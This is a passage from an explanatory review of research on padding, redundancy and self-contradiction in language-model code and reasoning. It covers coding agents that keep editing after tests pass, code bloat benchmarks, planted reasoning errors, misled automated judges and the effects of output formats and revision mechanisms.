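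The figure can also miss errors, because an answer that includes the accepted solution and adds a broken alternative still counts as full coverage. Hu and colleagues did not compile or simulate the code, since many answers on both sides consist of fragments or explanation that can't run alone. The study therefore measures agreement with one expert's solution and does not report an error rate.

Even the agreement may be slightly overstated. The Stack Overflow posts are older than the models, so the training data may have included some of the accepted answers.

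### Removing the surplus

Hu and colleagues also built a system to shorten such answers. A model first identifies the type of question and what the user wants, then drafts an answer. The system then separates the *core answers*, which directly address the question, from the rest of the draft.

Language models in three roles then debate the core answers. One proposes, one challenges, and one reflects on the exchange and makes the decision if they have not agreed after three rounds. They consider all the core answers together, so they can drop one that repeats a better one. The system then keeps, shortens or deletes each remaining passage according to the type of question. For example, it keeps design notes when the user asked for new code, but deletes closing summaries.

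On the same 363 questions, the average number of core answers fell from 4.0 to 2.5, and the remaining text became 31% shorter. The average score a language model judge gave the core answers rose from 3.71 to 4.67 out of 5. The judge's scores closely matched people's scores on 40 sampled answers, but Hu and colleagues acknowledge that such a judge may favour concise writing for its own sake.

Qwen3.5's refined answers contained 48.1% of the core content in the experts' accepted answers, up from 43.2% for its unedited answers. For DeepSeek-V4, the share rose from 56.5% to 59.4%. With a single prompt that told the model to remove redundancy, the shares were only 37.5% and 54.3%, lower than for the unedited answers, so simply asking for less repetition seems to have removed some of the content that mattered.

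Hu and colleagues also report that 97% to 99% of the deleted passages contained nothing from the accepted answer. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because experts include little background in their answers. Most deleted background would be missing from those answers whether or not it was useful.

In one case, a user asked about code that would not compile. The draft contained two fixes and a complete corrected version of the code. The debate kept the fixes and deleted the complete version because it only repeated them, and the judge gave the result full marks. The deletion loses no information, but an engineer who wanted code to paste into a project would probably have preferred to keep the complete version.

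### Padding inside the code

The code itself can contain padding too, most visibly in its comments. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that classifies numbers. The line that tests whether `x` is greater than zero has a comment above it explaining that the code checks whether the number is greater than 0.

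One study compared functions written by five models with functions that people wrote before 2022, using 2,735 tasks from open-source projects and a site for programming exercises. Automatic readability scores differed little overall. The model's function scored higher in 57% of comparisons on the open-source tasks and 51% on the exercises.

Model and human code had different faults. For each of 1,000 tasks, Ye and colleagues paired the most readable model version with the human one and labelled what was wrong with the less readable function. The human function was the less readable one in 733 of the pairs, yet they found redundant comments in only 3 functions by people, compared with 24 by models. Missing comments were more common in the human code, with 60 cases compared with 10 in the models' code. The most common fault in the models' code was excessive complexity, with 48 cases.

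The researchers chose the best of five model versions for every task, so these numbers may understate how often a typical reply contains such comments.

### Agents that carry on after solving the problem

A coding *agent* is a model that can write files, run commands and read the results over several turns. If it has tests to run, it can check whether its program works and stop once it does. Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, examined whether agents stop at that point. They had five models attempt 100 programming-contest problems in each of four languages (Python, Java, Rust and OCaml), for a total of 2,000 runs. The agents could see all the tests and were instructed to submit as soon as their program passed.

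Afterwards, the researchers ran every intermediate program against the tests, including programs the agent had never tested. This showed when an agent first had a correct solution. The table gives the median number of tokens for successful runs in Python.

| Model | Tokens up to the first correct program | Tokens after it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 1,820 | 3,628 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 1,756 | 294 |
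| GLM-5.2 | 758 | 117 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 878 | 104 |
| GPT-5.5 | 606 | 42 |

Gemma typically wrote twice as much after solving a problem as before. In Rust the gap was larger, with 7,312 tokens after the first correct program and 2,026 before it. GLM's 117 tokens after its first correct program are enough for little more than running the tests and submitting the program.

Some work after the first correct program is necessary, because the agent has to run the tests to confirm that the program is correct. Wu and colleagues therefore also counted the tokens written after the agent itself had run the tests and they had all passed. After that point, Gemma wrote a median of 698 tokens in Python and GLM wrote 79.

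This second count leaves out runs in which the agent never got a passing test result, including some of Gemma's most wasteful ones. In 44 runs across the four languages, Gemma wrote a correct program but never got a passing result, and in 43 of those it never ran the tests. Sixteen of the 44 were in Python, where Gemma went on for a median of 45,518 tokens. Software that stops an agent when its tests pass would not have helped in the 43 runs without tests.

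Much of the extra work was polishing. Wu and colleagues classified 258 edits in which Gemma replaced one passing Python program with another. About a third were cosmetic, such as renaming or adding comments, and 22% were meant to make the program faster. In one run, Gemma had a correct solution on its second turn but judged the logic wrong and rewrote it on the third. On the ninth turn it added only comments. On the twelfth it changed the recursion limit, although the program used no recursion, and then ran out of time without submitting anything.

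### A working program that Gemma broke

Polishing can also break a correct answer. In another Python run, Gemma wrote a program that passed every test. It then reasoned that the program seemed correct but might be too slow, and tried to optimise it. The optimised version failed every test. Gemma repaired the program, and it passed again. Gemma then made another change that caused some tests to fail, and submitted that version.

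By the break-even rule, further edits were not worth making, because the instructions said that only these tests mattered, and a program that passed them all had nothing left to repair. In ordinary software projects, the tests are rarely complete, so further checking may find a real bug.

Such a failure was rare. In Gemma's Python runs, this was the only time a program that had just started passing every test failed them all after the next edit. It was much more common for continuing to waste tokens.

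Gemma's OCaml runs show a different kind of reversal. The model often could not get its program to compile, and in 31% of the steps where it remained stuck, it went back to a program it had already tried. On one problem it spent seven turns alternating between two earlier failed programs, repeating them character for character. It got unstuck when it identified the specific error, and the same algorithm then compiled and passed. Edits that fixed a named error accounted for 60% of the times Gemma got unstuck in OCaml.

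### A 35-line program with 3,439 lines of comments

For one Java problem, Qwen produced a 35-line solution with 3,439 lines of comments. Wu and colleagues present this as an example of a model that solves the problem in comments before it writes the program. The comments may have been useful for working out the solution, but they are padding in the finished file, and anyone who maintains the program has to find the code among them.

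The experiment limited Qwen's separate reasoning to 6,000 tokens, so the comments may have been reasoning that did not fit within the limit. Wu and colleagues did not test this. Stronger models with reasoning enabled also wrote their working into files. GPT-5.5 first wrote a file that contained only derivations in comments, then replaced it with a clean program. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the working for one problem in a separate file of 700 lines. Both models kept this lengthy working out of the program they delivered.

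### When the reasoning and the code disagree

A model can also write code that doesn't match its own description of the program. If the user sees the description, the mismatch is close to self-contradiction, for example when a function described as handling an empty list crashes on one.

In *Are They All Good?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for such mismatches in 1,023 programs written by the early reasoning models OpenAI o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The tasks were to write Python functions from open-source projects or implement requests for new features. Only 210 programs passed their tests. Reviewers then read the reasoning that led to the code.

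When the reasoning was correct, the code was still wrong 18.5% of the time, mainly because the models did not follow their own plans. When the code was correct, the reasoning contained a mistake 11.9% of the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models used other knowledge to correct faulty steps as they wrote the code.

These percentages have different bases, but a rough conversion to counts makes them comparable. If 11.9% of the 210 passing programs had faulty reasoning, that is 25 programs, which leaves 185 with correct reasoning. If those 185 are 81.5% of all the cases with correct reasoning, about 42 programs failed despite correct reasoning, only 5% of the 813 failures. Most of the other failures began earlier. The reviewers traced 53.6% of the problems to unclear or incomplete requests and 40.1% to the reasoning itself.

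A mismatch is therefore an uncommon cause of failure, but it can mislead a reviewer. A reviewer who judged each program by its plan alone would have approved those 42 broken programs and rejected 25 that worked.

### How code grows when agents extend it

Unlike a contest program, which is finished once it passes, most software has to change later, and whoever extends it inherits its padding. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens when agents repeatedly extend their own code. Its 36 problems are divided into 196 stages. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files, and later stages add other programming languages, more complex search patterns and automatic fixes. At every stage the agent receives the new requirements and its earlier code, but not the previous conversation or the tests.

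The researchers define verbosity as the share of lines that are duplicates of other code or that match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code:

$$\text{Verbosity} = \frac{\text{lines that are duplicated, wasteful or both}}{\text{all lines}}$$

If a program of 200 lines has 50 wasteful lines and 40 duplicated ones, and 10 of these are both, its verbosity is 80/200, or 0.40.

They also measure *structural erosion*, the degree to which complexity collects in a few overgrown functions. Each function *f* gets a mass based on its number of lines and its cyclomatic complexity *CC*, which counts the independent paths through it:

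$$\text{mass}(f) = CC(f) \times \sqrt{\text{lines}(f)}$$

Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions whose complexity exceeds 10. Suppose a program has one function with 100 lines and a complexity of 20, and ten functions that each have 16 lines and a complexity of 3. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have 12 each, so erosion is 200/320, or about 0.63.

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models and compared their code with 473 Python projects, mostly written by people. Each step in the table is one stage for an agent or one sampled code change for a project.

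| | Agents | Existing projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Increase in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Increase in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

Verbosity rose in 75.5% of the agents' runs. The increase came almost entirely from duplication, which grew by 96%, while wasteful patterns became only 0.3% more frequent. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 replaced a standard tool for reading command-line options with its own loop. The loop handled seven options with nearly identical pairs of branches instead of one shared helper function. Over eight stages, the program's main function grew from 38 to 240 lines.

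The comparison with existing projects somewhat exaggerates the difference in verbosity. The researchers designed their list of wasteful patterns for agent-written code, drawing partly on complaints on social media, so it probably catches agents' habits better than people's. A stage and a sampled change may also involve very different amounts of work, which makes the growth rates hard to compare. Neither problem explains why the agents' own code became more duplicated from one stage to the next.

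### Cleaner code did not pass more tests

No agent in *SlopCodeBench* solved any problem from start to finish. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the stages. As the programs grew, the share of solutions that passed the tests of basic functions fell from 64.6% at the first stage to 35.5% at the last. The later stages may have been harder, so this decline doesn't prove that bloated code caused the failures.

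A test of different instructions gives some evidence against that explanation. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to avoid a list of verbose and over-engineered patterns, its average verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21 and its erosion from 0.49 to 0.21. Yet it fully passed only 18 stages (9.2%), down from 29. If bloat had been the main reason for the failures, the cleaner programs should have done better. However, the instructions might have caused other problems that masked a benefit. The runs also lasted at most eight stages, while the problems caused by untidy code in a real project can build up over years.

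The instructions also lowered the starting level of bloat but generally did not slow its growth. Only GPT-5.4's code improved between the first stage and the last. In other settings, such instructions have not helped even at the start. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve generated code and then tested a selection of methods. When models had a single attempt at a task, asking for high-quality code increased the number of maintainability problems that an automatic analyser found in every model's code.

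*SlopCodeBench* tested models that newer ones have surpassed. Kadam tested thirteen more recent models and found that the more capable ones generally wrote code that was easier to maintain, so the 2.3-fold gap in verbosity may no longer hold for the best models.

### Whether long reasoning leads to long code

Kadam found no direct measurement of whether verbose reasoning leads to verbose code, though it seems natural to expect longer programs from models that write so much before they answer. In the review, Kadam lists length bias in preference training and the averaging rule in GRPO as plausible causes of verbosity, but notes that nobody has directly studied how either affects code quality.

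Length is also a poor guide to quality in code. Kadam cites an earlier comparison in which models' programs were shorter than the reference solutions but more complicated. Cutting such a program further could make it harder to understand.

The experiment by Wu and colleagues offers a hint that reasoning can get longer without the code getting longer. For the three open models, the median run used 2,972 tokens in Java and 6,706 in OCaml, but the final programs were almost equally long, at 276 tokens in Java and 272 in OCaml. The extra text in the OCaml runs went mostly into repairing errors. However, the two languages differ in many ways, and the totals include failed attempts as well as reasoning, so the experiment does not test whether longer reasoning makes code longer.

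In *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025) asked six models to solve 100 programming tasks in numbered steps, then told them to redo the tasks they had solved in fewer steps. Cutting 10% to 30% of the steps often preserved success on standard tasks but greatly reduced it on hard ones. The evidence is thin because only 14 tasks were hard and the models used about six steps on average, so a 10% cut is less than one step.

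Xue and colleagues studied whether the code still worked, not how long it was. They also had 21 people assess the reasoning, who most often found that it failed to consider edge cases, such as the empty list that breaks the first `average` function. A model that skips this check may write a program that is shorter only because it lacks something it needs. To find out whether long reasoning produces padded code, researchers would have to vary the reasoning in the same way and compare the length and duplication of programs that pass the same tests.

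## Wrong steps and conflicting conclusions in mathematics and question answering

Suppose a word problem says that a girl has 5 apples and buys 3 more. Partway through its working, a model writes that she buys 7 more, for a total of 12. Three things can happen next:

| What the model does | How it continues | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the wrong step | "So she has 8 apples." | Right |
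| Corrects it openly | "Wait, she buys 3, not 7, so she has 8." | Right |
| Builds on it | "She now has 12 apples." | Wrong |

This example is adapted from Jia and Mu (2026), *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. The reply that ignores the wrong step reaches the right answer but contradicts itself, because it gives the total first as 12 and then as 8 without retracting either. The reply that builds on the mistake is wrong but consistent from that point on.

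### Planting a wrong step

To measure how often each outcome occurs, Jia and Mu started with questions that Google's Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly in at least three steps. They altered one step, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue from there in the same turn, because in a new turn it could have solved the question again from the beginning.

The questions came from GSM8K (school word problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks, such as logic puzzles). The last three columns show what happened in 21,238 continuations.

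| Questions | Model's original accuracy | Error ignored | Error corrected | Error carried through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The model carried the wrong step through more often on questions it found harder. Llama 3.1 8B, which was less accurate than Gemma on all three sets, carried the error through in 12.4%, 62.8% and 65.5% of cases. Jia and Mu suggest that a model can answer easy questions without relying on its written working, but needs the working for hard ones and so repeats the mistake. Errors planted a quarter of the way into the working also carried through more often (33.5%) than those planted three quarters of the way in (22.5%).

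These rates apply to planted mistakes, not to mistakes a model makes itself. Some of the planted steps are sentences a model is unlikely to write, such as one stating that the answer is clearly the Golgi apparatus because it produces the cell's energy. The model had also just answered each question correctly, so it was capable of getting the step right. A model that makes its own mistake may lack the knowledge to notice it, so the error could carry through more often.

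### Separating difficulty from the type of error

The three sets of questions differ in the type of error inserted as well as in difficulty. On GSM8K, Jia and Mu changed a number or an arithmetic operation. On the other two sets, they inserted false statements, for example by ruling out the right option or drawing a misleading analogy. To separate the two factors, they added false statements to GSM8K solutions and changed numbers in a hard arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard. The table shows how often the error carried through.

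| Type of error | GSM8K | Hard arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statement | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Both types of error did more damage on the harder task. A statistical analysis of all the continuations attributed 98.8% of the variation it could explain to difficulty and 0.8% to the type of error. Even so, the two types differed by 46 percentage points on hard arithmetic. This gap seems to be specific to arithmetic, because changed numbers did slightly less damage than false statements on two other tasks, counting objects and evaluating true-or-false expressions. The size of the change hardly mattered, since adding 1 to a number was about as harmful as doubling it.

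The clearest evidence that difficulty affects how often errors carry through comes from comparing MMLU subjects, which all had the same format and types of error. Errors carried through in 7.5% of cases in high-school psychology, which was easy for Gemma, and 53.7% in "global facts".

Jia and Mu also tested a seven-billion-parameter model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. It carried errors through in only 5.1% of cases on GSM8K, 2.7% on MMLU and 16.8% on BIG-Bench Hard, although its original accuracy was lower than Gemma's on all three. They attribute these low rates to checking behavior that comes from reinforcement learning. The placement of the errors may also have lowered the rates, because Jia and Mu altered only steps that the model wrote after its reasoning trace, when it may already have worked out the answer.

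### Ignored or corrected?

It is easy to tell whether an error led to a wrong answer, but harder to tell whether a model that recovered had ignored the error or corrected it. In one case, the planted step gave the value of "not True" as True, and the model then calculated with the right value without mentioning the error. Jia and Mu instructed the language model they used as a judge to count this as a correction.

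The share of recoveries labelled as ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89% across four versions of the judge's prompt. Two people then labelled 500 continuations. The study had counted 119 of these as corrections, but the two people judged that the model had ignored the error in 86 of them. Open correction is therefore probably rarer than the first table suggests, and more of the right answers follow a false statement that the model never withdrew.

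The 40.9% figure for BIG-Bench Hard is probably also too high, because the scoring software misread some answers that were words or option letters. In a small random sample, the two people found that 24% of errors on these questions carried through, compared with 44% according to the study's own labels. The three sets stayed in the same order, with 15% for MMLU and none for GSM8K.

### Copying a stated answer

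A model may also copy a wrong answer from the altered text without reasoning from it. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models correct working for GSM8K problems, followed by a line that stated a wrong answer. Models with three to seven billion parameters gave that wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases. A model with 14 billion parameters did so in 30% of cases, and one with 32 billion in about 1%.

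Whether a solution includes a line stating the answer matters for any experiment that alters the end of the solution. When Garcia corrupted the last third of each solution, the accuracy of a small Qwen model fell by 76 percentage points. When the solutions had no answer line, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points. Most of the drop therefore came from corrupting the answer line, not the reasoning above it.

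Jia and Mu saw something similar when they inserted sentences asserting a wrong answer into Llama's GSM8K solutions. In 97.7% of cases Llama wrote nothing more, as if the solution were finished. They left this test out of their main comparison. For Gemma on MMLU, a confident assertion of a wrong answer carried through in 31% of cases, compared with 8.5% for a false premise. Some of the errors that carried through may therefore be copied answers. Copying is a less likely explanation for the hard arithmetic task, where the altered numbers usually belonged to intermediate steps.

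### Right working, wrong answer

Even without interference, a model sometimes gets every step right and still gives the wrong answer. Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026), in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, tested this with logic problems in which a model uses operators to combine true and false values one after another. Some operators had invented names, and the prompt defined how each one worked.

Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, gave the wrong answer to 31 of 450 problems with seven operations. In all 31, the last step of its working correctly arrived at True, but the model then answered False. When Rao and colleagues showed it the same working in a new conversation and asked what the last step had computed, it gave the right value every time. GPT-4 could likewise recognise, when asked separately, that the factors it had given for prime numbers were false.

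The cause is unclear. The errors all went in the same direction, which suggests a bias towards "False". Rao and colleagues propose that at seven operations the model stops reliably giving the answer its working leads to. But most of the errors disappeared with eight to ten operations, so their explanation also requires the model to become more careful on longer problems. In a separate run of 300 problems, the model made 34 such errors, but none when the prompt told it to look up each step in the operator's table and write down the result. The explicit steps evidently helped, even though the original working was already correct.

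### How often final answers contradict themselves

In another example, a derivation finds that *x* = 3, confirms it by substitution, and then gives *x* = 5 as the final answer. Wang and colleagues include this in the instructions for the judge in their benchmark, which distinguishes four forms of contradiction:

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Two different final conclusions | A bronze vessel is a *zun* at the start of the reply and a *ding* at the end |
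| Incompatible properties of one object | A block in a sliding puzzle is horizontal, and later vertical |
| Incompatible values of one quantity | An image contains six circles, three on the left and four on the right |
| A derivation that conflicts with the answer | *x* = 3 passes the check, but the answer is *x* = 5 |

They tested 25 models that can answer with or without thinking first, using 2,415 questions about images. The judge assessed only the text the user receives. It also looked for unnecessary repetition, a kind of padding. The table shows the share of replies with each fault for five of the models.

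| Model | Contradiction, no thinking | Contradiction, thinking | Repetition, no thinking | Repetition, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 26.9% | 34.5% | 38.9% | 29.9% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 7.6% | 3.1% | 25.6% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.7% | 0.2% | 15.7% | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.2% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Averaged over all the models, with and without thinking, 2.7% of replies contradicted themselves and 8.5% were repetitive. The largest Qwen model almost never contradicted itself, but without thinking it still repeated itself in nearly one reply in six, so a low rate of contradiction does not always mean a low rate of repetition. Thinking first reduced repetition in all five models and contradiction in all but the smallest.

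These faults are probably less common in everyday use, because Wang and colleagues chose questions that tend to provoke them. However, their figures for contradiction leave out many visible reversals. When a reply reverses a conclusion within reasoning that should have stayed hidden, the judge counts it as leaked reasoning, not contradiction. Leaked reasoning appeared in 12.8% of replies on average, and in 18.9% of Claude Opus 4.8's replies without thinking.

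### What training changed

Wang and colleagues then trained two smaller Qwen models with GRPO and tested the replies the models gave without thinking. One version of each model earned a reward only for correct answers. The other earned the same reward but lost a little of it if a reward model detected one of the faults.

| Model and training | Correct | Contradictory | Repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|
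| 4B, before training | 45.7% | 13.0% | 33.0% |
| 4B, correctness only | 48.1% | 13.8% | 43.8% |
| 4B, correctness and penalties | 47.3% | 11.0% | 18.8% |
| 8B, before training | 49.4% | 9.7% | 25.3% |
| 8B, correctness only | 50.6% | 9.9% | 36.3% |
| 8B, correctness and penalties | 50.7% | 10.9% | 15.2% |

Rewarding correctness alone raised repetition by about 11 percentage points in both models. This is more direct evidence of padding than a rise in total length, because the judge looked for repetition in the text meant for the user. The penalties brought repetition well below its original level but had little effect on contradiction, which fell by two points in the smaller model and rose by about one in the larger.

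The design of the reward may explain the difference. A correct answer received 1 point, minus 0.05 for repetition but only 0.02 for contradiction. A wrong answer received no points whether or not it contradicted itself. Contradiction is also harder to detect than repetition, so any penalty for it is less reliable.

### What a score for the final result hides

During this training, the software judged whether an answer was correct by the last result the model had put in a box, without comparing that result with the derivation. The reply that derives 3 and boxes 5 therefore gets full marks if the right answer to the equation is 5, even though its own derivation contradicts that result. If the right answer is 3, it gets no points, just like a reply with bad algebra.

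Other software might give the same reply a different score. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) compares rules for extracting answers and shows that they can pick out different parts of the same output, including text from the reasoning. A rule that takes the answer from the derivation would record 3, while one that takes the last value would record 5.

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a solution in which a wrong equation gives *x* = −827 and the next line states the correct answer, *x* = 73. Scoring only the final answer would give this solution the same mark as a sound one. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), 66 of 996 correct answers, or 6.6%, came with reasoning that scored very low. A low score does not always mean a contradiction, since the reasoning may just leave out expected steps.

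*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) examines how serious such hidden errors are. Physicists and language models looked for the first false step in each of 237 solutions that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave to hard physics questions. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 contained a false step, but only two of these errors undermined the argument for the answer. In one, the question asked how many of a set of values were below 14. The model wrongly claimed that two of the values were identical, but both were below 14 (about 11.79 and 11.85), so its count was right.

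In the other 22 solutions, the false step was in a passage that the model abandoned or repaired, in a side remark, or in a calculation whose error did not affect the result. Such errors do not harm a student who only needs the answer, but they do harm one who copies a false side remark into an essay. The exact counts are uncertain because, when the physicists and the models both reported an error, they identified the same first false step only about half the time.

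### How automated judges miss a conflict

A judge that reads the whole solution could find these errors, but Yeadon and colleagues found that automated judges rely heavily on the final answer. They asked eight models to look for false steps, first without the correct answer and then with it. Having the correct answer raised the detection rate by 30 percentage points for solutions with a wrong final answer. For the 24 solutions with a correct final answer and a false step, the rate fell by 8 points, a change small enough to be due to chance.

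They then gave seven of the judges a false "correct" answer that matched the solution's wrong conclusion. The rate at which these judges reported errors was 39 points lower than when they had no answer. In 177 cases, a judge had previously identified the exact step where the solution first went wrong. When given the false answer, the judge passed the solution in 98 of those cases.

Conversely, when the judges were given sound solutions with a wrong answer key, they reported errors 58 points more often. In 83% of the newly reported cases, they blamed a step in the working, although Yeadon and colleagues had found no error there. Faulty answer keys are a realistic problem, since 16 of the 99 questions that the researchers reviewed closely had one.

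Contradictions are hard to detect even without a misleading answer key. Wang and colleagues compared several judges with human labels on 2,500 replies, using a score that combines precision and recall. The judges scored between 82% and 88% on repetition, but the best scored only 62.5% on contradiction. When that judge reported a contradiction, people agreed 54% of the time.

This makes very low rates of contradiction hard to interpret. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 replies contradict themselves, and that a judge catches 7 of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag about 17 replies, about 10 of them wrongly. The difference between 0.2% and 0.7% in the benchmark could therefore come largely from the judge's mistakes.

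A conflict is easier to miss when the two statements are far apart and differ by only a qualifier. Tang and colleagues planted contradictions of this kind in conversations and gave a judge credit only if it identified the better of two conversations, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. In 94 of 96 pairs with a contradiction, some of the 21 judges succeeded and others failed. The judges split less often on invented answers, in 104 of 156 pairs. In some of the failures, the judge may have found the flaw but mislabelled it, because the weaker judges chose the label "evasion" much more often than that flaw occurred.

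*AutoRubric* (2025) uses a stricter judge that works out which conclusion the reasoning supports and compares it with the final answer. This judge should reject the reply that derives *x* = 3 and answers *x* = 5, whichever value is right. It could still pass a solution whose contradiction is in a remark that doesn't affect the result.

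## Ways to revise before answering and to stop in time

Fine-tuning on retractions, corrected reward models and Dr. GRPO are all meant to change a model's habits through training. Developers can also change how a model produces its answer by having it reason first, letting it rewrite text, stopping it once a check succeeds, or asking it to be brief. Each of these methods has drawbacks, and some have made answers worse.

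### Reasoning before the answer

Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, measured how much the order of reasoning and answer affects accuracy. They hid three or four numbers in a passage of about 1,000 tokens and asked models to find them and put them into a formula such as (X + Y) × Z. Qwen2.5 7B got 91.8% of the problems right when it wrote its reasoning first, and 29.4% when it had to write the answer first.

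Software often dictates this order without anyone intending it. Programs that use a model's output usually require a structured format such as JSON, in which each piece of information has a named field. An autoregressive model fills in the fields from top to bottom. Suppose a program asks whether 9,677 is prime:

```json
{"is_prime": false, "reasoning": "9,677 = 13 × 745"}
```

The model has to choose `true` or `false` before it writes any reasoning, as GPT-4 did when it opened its replies with "Yes" or "No". Putting `reasoning` first fixes this without extra computation. Instructions can cause the same problem. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that telling a model to begin with its conclusion cancelled the benefit of a prompt meant to make it reason in steps.

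A format that leaves no room for reasoning does the most damage. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) tested GPT-4o mini, an older model, on hard mathematics problems:

| Required output | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Free text with reasoning | 60% |
| Any valid JSON | 51% |
| JSON with long instructions about its fields | 34% |
| A forced function call | 10% |

The nine-point gap between free text and simple JSON could be chance. In the last case, the model wrote only the values the function needed and no reasoning.

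### Separating the reasoning from the format

Models can still be less accurate in a structured format than in free text, even when the reasoning field comes first. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, used that order in JSON and three other formats, and tested models on mathematics, science and logic. All six open models did worse on average than when they answered freely. Their structured responses were usually shorter, by a median of 162 tokens, so the format may have led them to write out less of their reasoning.

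Lee and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, the model answers freely and then puts its answer into the required format in a second call. This clearly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in 2, but used about twice as many tokens. In the second, the model writes a reasoning trace before the structured output. This improved accuracy in 43 comparisons and had a larger average benefit (9.2 percentage points, compared with 6.8), but it lowered accuracy in 11, mostly on logic puzzles.

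Three newer closed models lost little or nothing when the prompt only asked for a format. But one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, lost 59 points on mathematics when software forced its output to follow XML, another structured format. In one reply, the answer field contained only a statement that the model would go on to solve the problem.

Researchers disagree about whether requesting a format or enforcing it does more harm. Enforcement blocks any token that would break the format. Lee and colleagues attribute an average loss of 3.9 points to the request and 1.6 to enforcement. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) finds enforcement more harmful, with losses of 1.2 points for Qwen3 8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 8B, an older model, accounts for most of that difference, so developers would do better to test their own model than to rely on either average.

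### When reasoning first does not help

Reasoning before answering can also make answers worse. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a system that picks the correct statement about an image. Putting the answer before the explanation corrected 29 of 500 answers and made 8 correct ones wrong. The paper proposes that writing about a wrong option can lead a model to choose it. Another model, told to reason first, gave no answer in 16 of 500 replies. When a question depends mainly on seeing what is in a picture, written reasoning may add little and give the model more chances to make a mistake.

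Neither order guarantees that the answer and the reasoning agree. In an example from *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026), LLaVA, a model that reads images, chose the right option in both orders after fine-tuning, but its explanations still partly conflicted with that option. Yao (2026), in *Self-Generated Error Training for Token Editing in Diffusion Language Models*, describes a simpler failure, in which a model reasons correctly but miscopies the last digit of the result.

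### A delete key

A model that could delete text would not need to retract it. *Reviser* (2026) describes small autoregressive models that can write a token, delete one, or move a cursor. They could return to an early mistake, but they almost never did. Of 68,526 deletions, all but 15 removed the token the model had just written.

To find out which mistakes the models would delete, the researchers planted a single token as if the model had just typed it:

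| Planted token | Probability that the model deletes it |
|---|---|
| A repeat of the token before it | 85–87% |
| A token from the nearby text, as in training | 51–53% |
| A random token | 14–19% |
| A plausible but wrong token | 5% |
| The correct token | 4% |

"Oder" in place of "Oker" is a plausible wrong token, and these models deleted such tokens about as rarely as correct ones. The ability to delete helps only if the model can detect an error, and these models mostly learned to detect the kinds of error they saw in training.

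### Rewriting a whole block

*Diffusion language models* work on many tokens at once. They start with a block of blanks or random tokens and improve it over several passes, using the text on both sides of each position. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *LLaDA2.1*, describe a model that can both fill blanks and replace tokens it has already written. For each block, it works as follows:

1. Start with every position blank.
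2. For each position *i*, find the most probable token $v^i$ and its probability $p^i$, given the prompt and the current state of the block.
3. If the position is blank and $p^i$ is above a threshold $\tau_{\text{mask}}$, write $v^i$ there.
4. If the position holds a different token and $p^i$ is above a second threshold $\tau_{\text{edit}}$, replace that token with $v^i$.
5. Repeat from step 2 until there are no blanks left and no token qualifies for replacement. Then freeze the block and start the next one.

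In the invented example below, $\tau_{\text{mask}}$ is 50%, $\tau_{\text{edit}}$ is 90%, and question marks stand for blanks.

| Pass | Text before the pass | Most probable river | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ? ? ? ? ? | Oder, 55% | The model writes "The", "Oder" and "Braunschweig" |
| 2 | The Oder ? ? Braunschweig | Oker, 80% | It writes "flows through" but keeps "Oder" |
| 3 | The Oder flows through Braunschweig | Oker, 93% | It replaces "Oder" with "Oker" |
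| 4 | The Oker flows through Braunschweig | Oker, 97% | Nothing, so the block is finished |

If the software waits until the block is finished before displaying it, the user never sees the wrong river.

The thresholds set the balance between speed and quality. With a low $\tau_{\text{mask}}$, the model quickly writes a rough draft and relies on later passes to correct it, which can leave stuttering repetitions. Bie and colleagues recommend the slower, more conservative settings for general chat.

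Replacing tokens one for one cannot shorten the text. *Beyond Replacement* (2026) therefore also lets the model remove a token or insert a blank to fill later. *Targeted Remasking* (2026) instead turns a doubtful token back into a blank, so the model can reject a token before finding a better one.

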